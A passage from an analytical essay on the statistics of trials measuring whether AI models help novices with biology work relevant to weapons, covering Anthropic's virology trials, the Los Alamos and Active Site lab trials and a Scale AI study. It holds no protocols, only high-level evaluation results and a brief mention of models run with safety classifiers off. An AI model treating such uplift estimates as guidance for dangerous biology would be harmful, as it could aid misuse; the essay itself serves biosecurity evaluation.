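The rubric's weights matter in the same way. In a hypothetical rubric with two halves, the control arm averages 40% on the first and 10% on the second, and the assisted arm averages 80% and 46%. Equal weights give Anthropic's averages of 25% and 63%. If the first half counts for 70% of the marks, the ratio of assisted to control scores is 2.3. If the second half counts for 70%, the ratio is 3.0. Outsiders cannot check how much the real weights matter because Anthropic has not published the rubric. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is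 necessary here but object that developers also leave out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores.

Anthropic has had trouble with human grading. On a separate test of 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 questions, and the older Sonnet 3.7 beat them on 18. Anthropic said the human graders had "low scoring reliability" and did not treat the result as evidence of a decline.

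The proxy's bias may also differ from one model to the next, which can change their ranking. One model might write convincing plans but give poor advice when something goes wrong, while another does the opposite. When several models' trial results are compared with their benchmark scores, this variation in bias would look like extra noise, and adding participants would not remove it.

### The virology trials

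In later system cards, Anthropic reports a harder written task, in which biologists with PhDs wrote a laboratory protocol for a demanding virology procedure. Deloitte designed the trial. The rubric has 96 points and lists 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The task is still a proxy because even a perfect protocol would be difficult for experts to carry out, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview notes.

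The table shows results from both kinds of trial beside the models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of troubleshooting questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Anthropic uses a strict version, in which a model must select every correct answer and no incorrect ones. Experts average 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The table gives a range for the three oldest models because Anthropic states only that they beat the experts and that no model before Opus 4.5 exceeded 0.429. Dashes mark results that Anthropic does not state.

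| Model | Planning trial: ratio | Virology trial: people with model / control | Task window | Mean score | Critical failures (of 18) | VCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 | – | – | 0.40 | 9.6 | 0.22–0.43 |
| Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | – | – | – | – | 0.22–0.43 |
| Opus 4 | 2.53 | – | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 | 0.22–0.43 |
| Opus 4.5 | – | 10 / 11 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 | 0.477 |
| Opus 4.6 | – | 10 / 6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 | 0.483 |
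| Mythos Preview | – | 12 / 6 | 3 days | – | 4.3 | 0.574 |

For Opus 4.5, in November 2025, Anthropic had set two warning signs in advance: a mean score more than twice the control arm's, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The measured score ratio was 1.97. If scores varied as much as in the planning trial, on the first reading of the ± figures, the 95% interval for that ratio would be about 1.5 to 2.6, so the result could easily have been above 2.

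The longer task window also makes it hard to compare Opus 4.5 with Opus 4. Judging by the reported ratios, the assisted score rose from 0.50 to 0.67 between the two trials, and the control score from about 0.27 to 0.34. Anthropic attributes the better control result to the extra days, so it compares each model only with its own control group. This removes the benefit of extra time that both arms share, but adds noise from a second small control group.

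Three months later, in the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported Opus 4.5's mean score as 0.61 instead of 0.67 and its critical failures as 5.6 instead of 5.8. It did not explain the changes. The drop in mean score is about two-thirds of the 0.09 gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the same card.

### Did Opus 4.6 do worse?

People with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, one more than people with the older Opus 4.5. Chance alone could explain the difference. Anthropic suggests that the shorter window, three days instead of four, may explain some of it, although participants in both trials had 16 hours to work.

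Anthropic does not give standard deviations for the number of failures, but it reports that the best protocol written with Opus 4.6 had two failures. If one of ten people had two failures and the group averaged 6.6, the standard deviation must be at least 1.6 and the standard error of the average at least 0.5. With a group this small, a difference of 1.0 between the two groups would not be statistically significant even if all ten people with Opus 4.5 had the same number of failures.

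A standard deviation of 2.5 in both groups is more realistic. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from 1.4 fewer failures with Opus 4.6 to 3.4 more, and the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 3.3 failures. Based on the trial, Opus 4.6 could be somewhat better than Opus 4.5, equally good or considerably worse. The VCT scores of 0.477 and 0.483 suggest that the two are about equal, and the trial gives no good reason to doubt that.

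A separate trial of creative biology in the Opus 4.6 card has the same limitation. Anthropic gave some of the 20 participants, all biologists with PhDs, access to a model and the rest only the internet. The assisted participants scored about twice as high as the control group, and Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With so few people in each group, the trial could miss a substantial difference between the two models.

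The improvement with Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, is more convincing but still uncertain. Its 12 users averaged 4.3 failures, 2.3 fewer than the users of Opus 4.6. With a standard deviation of 2.5 in both groups, the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 4.5 fewer failures, so the difference is barely significant. With a standard deviation of 3, it would not be significant. Anthropic is appropriately careful in calling the Mythos protocols significantly better than the control group's but only better "on average" than those from Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures in five runs without a person, so there is no sign that the biologists improved on what the model could do alone.

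The Mythos Preview group's average of 4.3 is below Anthropic's old warning line of 4.5, but Anthropic had lowered the line to 1.8 two months before publishing the result. After consulting experts, it argued that the lower line better represented the obstacles to turning a protocol into real work. Anthropic's remarks about the best and worst protocols imply a standard deviation of roughly 1 to 2.2 for the group. The 95% interval for the average is then about 3.7 to 4.9 with the smaller standard deviation and 2.9 to 5.7 with the larger. The trial clearly places Mythos Preview above the new line, but 12 people were too few to show whether it is above or below the old one.

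The new threshold is easy to defend, since a single critical failure ruins the procedure. But under it, a model can improve a lot without triggering the warning. As in OpenAI's trial, the estimated uplift is a better check on a screen than whether the result meets the threshold.

Only Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have both a virology result and an exact VCT score in the table. The model with the highest VCT score also did best in the virology trial, but the other two ranked in the opposite order. Sonnet 4 also had a higher ratio than Sonnet 3.7 in the planning trial but a lower VCT score. Someone judging the benchmark by these rankings would count two errors, but both trial differences are well within chance. A later section calculates how much this kind of noise weakens a correlation.

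### Mythos 5 and later models

Anthropic had dropped the virology protocol trial from its evaluations by June 2026, when it published the card for Claude Mythos 5. In one replacement, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the control group but gives no averages. A trial with groups this small has 80% power only for effects of about 2.2 standard deviations or more. In another, five teams of three planned a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. They reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic describes no control teams for that exercise.

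The strongest sign of danger came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, and Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so the result fits that interpretation, but it also fits a modest remaining advantage for the specialists. Because every team had the model, the exercise can't show how large the advantage would have been without it.

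Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It treats both Mythos 5 and the later Claude Opus 5 as able to help people with basic training produce known weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* goes further, stating that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the VCT, slightly below Mythos Preview. Anthropic published no averages for its human trials, so outsiders cannot check whether people using Mythos 5 also did slightly worse than those using Mythos Preview.

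## Two wet-lab trials: rare success and limited time

Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and later Active Site, had novices work in a real laboratory rather than only grading their plans. This brings the endpoint closer to the real concern, but the main result is yes or no, and in the larger trial nearly everyone failed.

### Ten novices at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos pilot had ten participants, all employees of the laboratory with no experience of bench work. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and five had only the internet. They had to get common bacteria to produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five assisted participants and one of the five control participants succeeded. After a second attempt the totals were four and three. (The paper mentions only one extra success in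 the control arm, which would make its total two. With five people per arm, that discrepancy changes the difference from 20 to 40 percentage points.)

The usual standard error formulas are unreliable with so few people, so the common substitute is Fisher's exact test. It holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates how often random assignment alone would divide them at least as unevenly between the arms. For example, if all five people in the assisted arm succeed and one of five in the control arm does, there are 210 possible sets of six successes among the ten participants. Five sets contain the whole assisted arm and one control participant, and five contain the whole control arm and one assisted participant, so the two-sided p-value is 10/210, or 0.048.

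| Assisted arm | Control arm | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.048 |
| 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.048 |
| 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.17 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.21 |
| 3 of 5 (first attempt) | 1 of 5 | 0.52 |
| 4 of 5 (both attempts) | 3 of 5 | 1.00 |

The difference is significant only if nearly everyone in one group succeeds and nearly everyone in the other fails. If the true success rates were 20% and 60%, as on the first attempt, a trial of this size would reach significance about one time in seven. Even if the model guaranteed success, the trial would reach significance only 74% of the time, because two or more of the five control participants would succeed on their own in about a quarter of trials.

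Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge this and would rather study how a model helps or hinders participants. Their own observations support that approach. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but some participants lost time reading its long answers.

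The pilot's task was also too easy to reveal much uplift, partly because an expert helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can finish. Experimenters could make a task harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples. A harder task raises power if the model still helps many people finish it. With no successes in the control arm and a true success rate of 60% in the assisted arm, the power of a ten-person trial rises from 14% to 34%. But if the task is too hard, nearly everyone in both arms may fail, as happened with the harder attack sequences in RAND's cybersecurity trial.

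### Eight weeks at Active Site

In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They attended 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, a total of 156 hours. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to an arm. The assisted arm could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off, while the control arm had internet access with AI tools blocked.

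The five tasks began with a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. Participants then had to keep human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), make a harmless virus (virus production) and measure the concentration of an RNA sample. The primary endpoint was success in the middle three tasks. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked.

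Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the arms together before testing, so the assessors did not know who had used a model. Most outcomes were determined by instruments and DNA sequencing, which removes most of the grading noise that affected the planning trials. The team lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level and switched to Fisher's exact test, but it made both changes before anyone analysing the data knew which arm was which.

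The trial produced a single result for a changing mixture of models, so it is awkward to check a single model's benchmark score against it. Participants could switch freely between models, and they gained access to GPT-5 during the sixth week. OpenAI's models produced 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%.

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four in the assisted arm and five in the control arm. Hong and colleagues report a resulting risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

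Two more successes in the assisted arm would have raised the ratio to 1.18. Active Site concedes in its plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The summary explains the low completion rate by multiplying the success rates for the three tasks, which is correct only if success in one task is unrelated to success in another. Participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production, so if cloning and virus production were unrelated, about two people in each arm would have completed all three tasks. Instead, five people did in one arm and four in the other. Success was concentrated in a few able people, and the comparison depends heavily on which arm they happened to be in.

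Other results also suggest that ability mattered. Among participants who took a nonverbal reasoning test at the end of the trial, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success in cell culture. (The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures.) Access to the models was associated with about 1.8 times the odds on the same task.

### How the trial lost its power

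Active Site planned the trial around much higher success rates, which it took from simulations based on pilot work.

| Task | Planned: control / assisted | Actual: control / assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% / 58% | 55% / 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% / 85.5% | 18% / 16% |
| Virus production | 42% / 63% | 12% / 18% |
| All three | 18.8% / 40.4% | 6.6% / 5.2% |

At the planned success rates for all three tasks, about 75 people per arm gave 90% power in a one-sided test. The planners were nearly right about cell culture in the control arm but far too optimistic about the other two tasks.

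Other people also overestimated how often participants would succeed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 people who predicted the result in advance. Their median forecasts of the success rate were 12% without a model and 27% with one. Superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Even if the overall medians had been correct, the trial's power would have been only about 70%.

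After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the actual control rate of 6.6%. They report 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (an assisted rate of 12%) and 73% for an odds ratio of 3 (an assisted rate of 17%). These figures look too high, because Fisher's exact test is conservative when successes are rare. A direct calculation for the one-sided version the team used gives about 24% and 58%. The trial was planned around an odds ratio of 2.9, so the lower-than-planned control rate alone was enough to remove much of its power.

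The reason is that the precision of a risk ratio depends mainly on the number of successes. If a and c are the numbers of successes in the two arms and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of participants, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

SE = √( 1/a + 1/c − 1/n₁ − 1/n₂ )

With 4 successes in one group and 5 in the other, the standard error of the log risk ratio is 0.65. Under the square root, the success counts add 0.45 and the group sizes, 153 participants in total, subtract only 0.03. Adding participants who all fail would therefore barely change the ratio's uncertainty.

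The next table applies this to a trial with 76 people per arm and a model that truly doubles the success rate. Dividing and multiplying the measured ratio by the factor in the third column gives the lower and upper ends of the interval. The power figures are rounded and are for a one-sided exact test.

| Base rate | Expected successes: control / assisted | Factor for the 95% interval | Power to detect a doubling |
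|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 / 61 | 1.35 | over 99% |
| 20% | 15 / 30 | 1.7 | 80% |
| 10% | 8 / 15 | 2.2 | 45% |
| 5% | 4 / 8 | 3.3 | 20% |

A trial large enough to detect a doubling from a base rate of 20% is close to useless for detecting a doubling from 5%. A later section gives the number of participants needed at the lower rate.

The absolute success rate was four out of 77, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%, which excludes the median forecast of 27%. If the true rate had been 16%, as the typical superforecaster expected, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about 0.4%. The trial is therefore good evidence that few novices could complete this work in eight weeks with mid-2025 models.

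The result is much weaker evidence about how much the models helped. The forecasters' medians imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed, partly because they misjudged how hard the tasks were even without AI, but they may not have been wrong about the ratio. They responded fairly cautiously when they learned of the result. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

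### What the deadline did

Participants who missed the eight-week cut-off counted as failures, and because cell culture came before virus production, slow progress on the first left less time for the second. Half of the control arm had passed cell culture by day 45 of 53, so the median participant had about a week left to produce a virus. Half of the assisted arm had passed by day 31, which left about three weeks. The extra time may partly explain why more assisted participants produced a virus. Among participants who passed cell culture, 26% of the assisted arm and 21% of the control arm produced one, a smaller relative gap than in the arms as a whole.

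Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. At Active Site, only the 95 people who had passed cell culture could try to produce a virus. If the team had given healthy cells to everyone else, all 153 could have tried, but the trial would then have provided less evidence about who could manage the whole sequence.

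The length of a trial can greatly affect both its statistical power and the risk ratio it measures. Suppose each novice has a constant weekly chance of completing the core sequence, and an AI model doubles that chance. If 6.6% of the control arm finish within eight weeks, 12.7% of the assisted arm do, and a trial of Active Site's size has about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference. After 32 weeks, the rates would be 24% and 42%, and the power about 70%. After five years, they would be 89% and 99%, and the risk ratio would have fallen from 1.9 to 1.1, even though the AI model still doubled the weekly chance. Real novices don't have a constant chance of success, since some give up and others would never succeed. But a success rate always depends on both ability and speed, so the risk ratio from an eight-week trial should not be used as an estimate of the ratio over a year.

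How realistic the deadline is depends on the threat, but few people planning an attack would have to stop after 156 hours. Parry and colleagues found that most forecasters expected success in these tasks to be strongly associated with success at a full virus project lasting several months, though nobody has tested this.

### Endpoints that recover information

The trial collected much more data than the nine successes. Hong and colleagues also examined individual tasks, the time people took and how far they got, and most of these comparisons favour the models.

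| Outcome | Assisted | Control | Effect (95% interval) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Primary, fixed in advance |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | Ratio 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | Secondary, fixed in advance |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | Ratio 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) | Supporting, fixed in advance |
| Average time to cell culture success | 33.3 days | 39.3 days | 6.0 days sooner (1.0 to 11.1) | Exploratory, fixed in advance |
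| Steps reached | Ahead on 21 of 22 | Ahead on 1 of 22 | 81% to 96% probability of benefit, by task | Exploratory |
| Typical task, all five pooled | – | – | Ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Post hoc |

Cell culture had a base rate near one half, so it offered the best chance of detecting an effect on success. The p-value was 0.059 in a one-sided test and would be about 0.1 in a two-sided test. Cell culture was also one of four secondary outcomes, and the team did not correct for testing several, arguing that each task involves a distinct skill. That argument is reasonable if a reader is interested in cell culture in particular, but less so if they pick out the best result after seeing all four.

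The result becomes significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025, among the 128 people in the per-protocol set, who attended at least 35 sessions or completed all five tasks. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the people who stay are comparable, since using a model might help weaker novices persist or frustrate them until they leave. Serious distortion seems unlikely because the losses were almost equal, with 12 people excluded from the control arm and 13 from the assisted arm, and two of the excluded people in each arm had passed cell culture anyway. The per-protocol figure still adds little to the result for all participants, because completing every task could qualify someone for the set, which made membership depend partly on the outcome, and because a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05.

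Time to success provides information that a yes-or-no endpoint doesn't capture. For cell culture, Hong and colleagues compared the average time to success up to the end of the trial, counting people who never succeeded as if they had finished on the last day. The six-day gain therefore reflects both faster work and a higher success rate. Measuring time doesn't help with the core sequence, because nearly everyone ran out of time before completing it. The same method gives 52.0 days for the assisted arm and 51.9 for the control arm, out of a possible 53.

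The choice of time measure also affects the result. In the warm-up task, the difference in average time had a p-value of 0.36, but a log-rank test, which compares the arms' success rates throughout the period, gave 0.016. The assisted arm's lead came early, and averaging over eight weeks diluted it.

Counting the steps people reached is potentially the most efficient approach. Hong and colleagues divided each of the last four tasks into a sequence of steps and fitted a proportional-odds model. This assumes that access to AI multiplies the odds of getting past every step by the same amount. In such a model, the information from a given number of participants is proportional to

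1 − Σ pᵢ³

where pᵢ is the share of participants who end at level i. With two levels and 9 successes among 153 people, the result is 0.17. With five levels and a fifth of the participants at each, it is 0.96. The second endpoint would provide as much information as the first would with nearly six times as many people.

The gain depends on the assumption, and the molecular cloning results cast doubt on it. Assisted participants were ahead at every step of that task except the last, where 16% succeeded compared with 18% of the control arm. They also placed their first orders for materials sooner, but ordered the correct materials at about the same rate as the control arm. Completing some early steps, such as starting a task or ordering any materials, can reflect confidence as much as competence. An endpoint built from these steps could show uplift from a model that gets people started quickly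 on the wrong approach.

The lead on 21 of 22 steps (16 of 17 in Active Site's summary) is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has passed the previous four, so a few strong participants can put an arm ahead at every step. If the steps were 22 independent coin flips, the chance of such a lead would be roughly one in 200,000. The ordinal models, which count each person once per task, provide moderate evidence of a benefit, with a probability between 81% and 96% depending on the task.

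Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model. Versions of the model that allowed for differences in participants' ability predicted the data much better than versions that did not. The chosen model estimates a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with an 86% probability of some benefit. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

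For the core sequence, the pooled statistical model turns the measured ratio of 0.79 into an estimate of 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. It assumes that effects are similar across tasks, so the tasks where the assisted arm did better raise the estimate. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and a sceptic could object that the warm-up and cell culture have little bearing on virus production. Even if the assumption holds, pooling mostly raises the lower end of the range, from 0.24 to 0.69, which makes it less plausible that the AI models seriously hurt performance. The upper end, which matters more for safety, falls only from 2.62 to 2.35, so a doubling remains almost as plausible as before.

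### Wrong advice and the null result

At first, the molecular cloning results suggested that the models had given adequate help and that participants had failed at the hands-on work. Of the 77 assisted participants, 60 ordered materials, and the original analysis recorded 56 of them as ordering the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task. This fits the idea that the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't easily learn from text.

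Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report a joint reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Many participants whom the trial had credited with ordering the correct DNA had ordered several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used an unsuitable combination, and four more had the right pieces but an unsuitable method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

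The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41%, instead of the 21% the original coding implies. With only 29 people, the 95% interval is about 26% to 59%. The analysts concluded that the models had often given wrong advice about a step done entirely on a computer. The mid-2025 models also performed poorly on badly written prompts.

The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because people who chose the wrong materials might also have been clumsier at the bench. Using the last attempt also raises the figure, because someone who started with a sound plan, failed at the bench and then switched to a bad plan would count as a planning failure. The 31 unworkable plans don't measure how often the models were wrong, since participants could misread or ignore good advice. The counts also cover only the assisted arm. Fourteen people in the control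 arm completed the task without any model, so poor advice may explain why the models added nothing, but a full comparison would have to include the control arm's mistakes.

SecureBio also has a position in this debate. Nine days before the reanalysis appeared, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warned biosecurity professionals in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on inexperience as a safeguard. Mak worked on both articles. SecureBio also created the VCT, one of the benchmarks whose value the trial seemed to cast doubt on. This is a reason to trust the counts more than the interpretation, though it doesn't affect the entries in the notebooks.

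The trial by Hong and colleagues is weak statistical evidence against the benchmarks, although they present their result as a gap between benchmarks and practical usefulness. Even if a benchmark had correctly predicted that the models would double the odds of success, the trial would have failed to confirm the prediction almost two times in three, by the team's own power calculation.

The transcripts are better evidence, though for a narrower claim. Active Site had chosen the models partly for their scores on benchmarks that included cloning problems, and the same models then gave novices poor advice about cloning. Benchmark questions are usually complete and well written, whereas a novice may leave out essential information and may not notice when the answer is wrong. At least part of this failure was in reasoning done on a computer, so a screen could in principle detect it if its questions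 resembled what novices type. A trial conducted entirely on computers can also expose this kind of failure, without the losses at the bench.

More recent benchmarks have only partly closed the gap. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests models on designing cloning experiments, but each problem is a single fixed request, so a model can't ask for missing details or react to a failed result. Its developers acknowledge that it does not directly measure whether models improve results in the lab. Their simulator reports only the first error that blocks a plan, so it can't show whether the later steps would have worked. The notebooks have the same limitation for the 31 people whose plans were unworkable.

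METR raises the opposite concern, that a trial may underestimate what a model can do. METR argues that the result depends on the participants' skill with AI as well as on the model, and that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. Active Site's data offer only limited support for the claim about skill. Participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed in cell culture, though the intervals are wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit.

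Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes in the transcripts and handle poor prompts better. They suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift. Testing new models on the problems that older ones got wrong is itself a capability screen, and probably a more relevant one than most, because the questions came from real novices. But it doesn't measure how people would act on the better answers.

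The trial's numbers give a rough upper limit on what better planning advice alone could have achieved. If all 60 people who ordered materials had used a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 assisted participants (32%) would have completed the cloning task, double the actual rate and well above the control arm's 18%. But most participants would still have failed at virus production. If completion of the core sequence, the primary endpoint, had doubled along with cloning, it would have been about 10% against 6.6% in the control arm, which is far from statistically significant in a trial of this size.

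Forecasters expect an even smaller change. After learning the 2025 result, their median prediction for the assisted arm in a 2026 repeat was 7%, rising to 11% by 2030. If they are right about 2026, another trial with 153 people would almost certainly fail to detect the improvement.

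## Scale AI and SecureBio: benchmark questions as the trial itself

In Active Site's cloning task, more of the assisted novices failed because their plans were unworkable than because they made mistakes at the bench. A computer-only trial can test planning on its own. Zhang and colleagues published one in February 2026 for SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. They had novices answer questions from eight biology benchmarks, some of which developers also use as capability screens, with or without AI models. Their main result was that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

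Ten participants, mostly from non-scientific fields such as English, film and communications, answered questions from six benchmarks over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, worked on the other two benchmarks, which consist of long coding and design tasks. Most did one task in one condition. Assisted participants could switch between models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Everyone submitted a best guess every 30 minutes, and stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last guess.

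### What the 4.16 refers to

The 4.16 is an odds ratio. After a statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.5. If the base rate is exactly 5%, the interval for the odds ratio corresponds to risk ratios from 2.4 to 5.3.

The table gives the average scores that Zhang and colleagues report, with dashes where they report none. VCT is the virology test that Anthropic also uses. HPCT and MBCT are similar tests on human pathogens and molecular biology. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many fields.

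| Benchmark | Time limit | Tasks | People per task | Control | Assisted | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 1.5 hours | 60 | 2 | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | – |
| HPCT | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | 0.411 (average) |
| MBCT | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 | – | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench | 1.5 hours | 28 | 2 | – | 0.422 | – | 0.605 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 hours | 18 | 1 | – | 0.278 | – | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) |
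| World Class Biology | 6 hours | 20 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| ABC-Bench, one of three coding tasks | 5 hours | 1 | 15 | 0.167 | 0.778 | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 1 | 15 | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – |

Assisted novices did better than controls on seven of the eight benchmarks. The control scores on the VCT are close to what guessing could produce. The VCT gives no partial credit, so a random guess at a question with four statements is right 6% of the time. With control scores this low, a small change in them would change the ratio for this benchmark a lot.

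The coding results depend on very few people. If the ABC-Bench task in the table was scored pass or fail, the averages match seven of nine assisted participants passing and one of six in the control arm. Fisher's exact test then gives a two-sided p-value of 0.04, and one more pass in the control arm would have made the difference statistically insignificant. Nobody in either arm scored above zero on another of the three ABC-Bench tasks.

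The control arm scored slightly higher on Long-Form Virology, the longest task, although Scale AI writes in its summary that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone a key scientific paper, so the control arm didn't have to search for it. That is plausible, but with about seven people in each arm, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 1.6 standard deviations or more.

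### Experts and models alone

Zhang and colleagues report that assisted novices beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. Even with two independent assisted answers per question, the standard error is about 4 percentage points on the VCT and 5.5 on the HPCT. The novices led by 5.5 and 10.3 points, both less than two standard errors before allowing for any noise in the experts' scores. The same is true of the experts' lead on the MBCT. It would be safer to say that assisted novices were roughly as accurate as experts who had less time.

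The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the MBCT, the models alone scored 0.492, almost twice the assisted novices' 0.253. People using AI for medical advice also did much worse than the models alone, as a later section describes. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that some novices rejected correct answers the models had given them.

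Humanity's Last Exam is the main exception, with assisted novices scoring 0.278 and the best model alone 0.211. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. Sampling noise and exposure to the questions online explain the result at least as well. A score of 0.278 is what 5 correct answers out of 18 would give, and its standard error is about 0.10. A few participants had also found the benchmark's questions posted in full online, which led the team to stop collecting data for it early.

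### Why 300 answers are not 300 observations

The six question benchmarks produced hundreds of answers, but from only ten people. A careful participant tends to do well on many questions and a careless one badly on many, so each extra answer from the same person adds less information than an answer from someone new. Statisticians measure this with the intra-class correlation, the share of the total variation in answers that comes from differences between people. If each person gives m answers, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

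Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intra-class correlation

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. For ten people who answer 30 questions each:

| Intra-class correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 122 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 44 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 |

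Asking each person more questions helps only up to a point. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, ten people can never provide more information than 100 independent answers would, even if they answer thousands of questions.

Alternating between conditions avoids much of this loss, because each person serves as their own control. Suppose the true accuracies are 5% and 18%. If all 300 answers were independent and split evenly, the standard error of the difference would be 3.6 percentage points. If five people always had a model and five never did, a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person would raise it to 7.1 points. Having all ten people alternate cancels out differences in general ability but leaves differences in how much each person gains from a model. If those gains have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error is 4.4 points, and adding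 questions without adding people cannot bring it below 2.5.

Zhang and colleagues used mixed models to analyse features of the written responses, such as length and expressed confidence. These models include a separate random term for each participant and each question, so that many answers from one person aren't treated as answers from many people. Their preferred version also let the effect of having an AI model vary from person to person. They don't specify the statistical model behind the headline odds ratio, except to say that it adjusts for variability.

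As a rough check, about 260 independent answers per arm would produce an interval this wide if the raw accuracies were around 10% and 33%, which fits the scores in the table. The ten people gave about 200 or about 400 answers per arm, depending on whether the "people per task" figures cover both arms or each arm separately. So the headline interval was widened at most modestly to account for repeated answers from the same people. That may be right because of the alternation, but only if the models helped all ten people by fairly similar amounts. Whatever the interval, ten people are a weak basis for a claim about novices in general.

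The unit of analysis causes a more visible problem in another of the study's best-known figures, that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty with the models' safeguards. The percentages reported for assisted participants fit a total of 77, and 89.6% is 69 of 77, but only 57 people took part in the whole study. Some people must therefore be counted more than once, perhaps once for each benchmark. The figure also includes everyone whose notes did not mention such difficulty, though some of them may have had it.

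### Alternation, expectations and a new model

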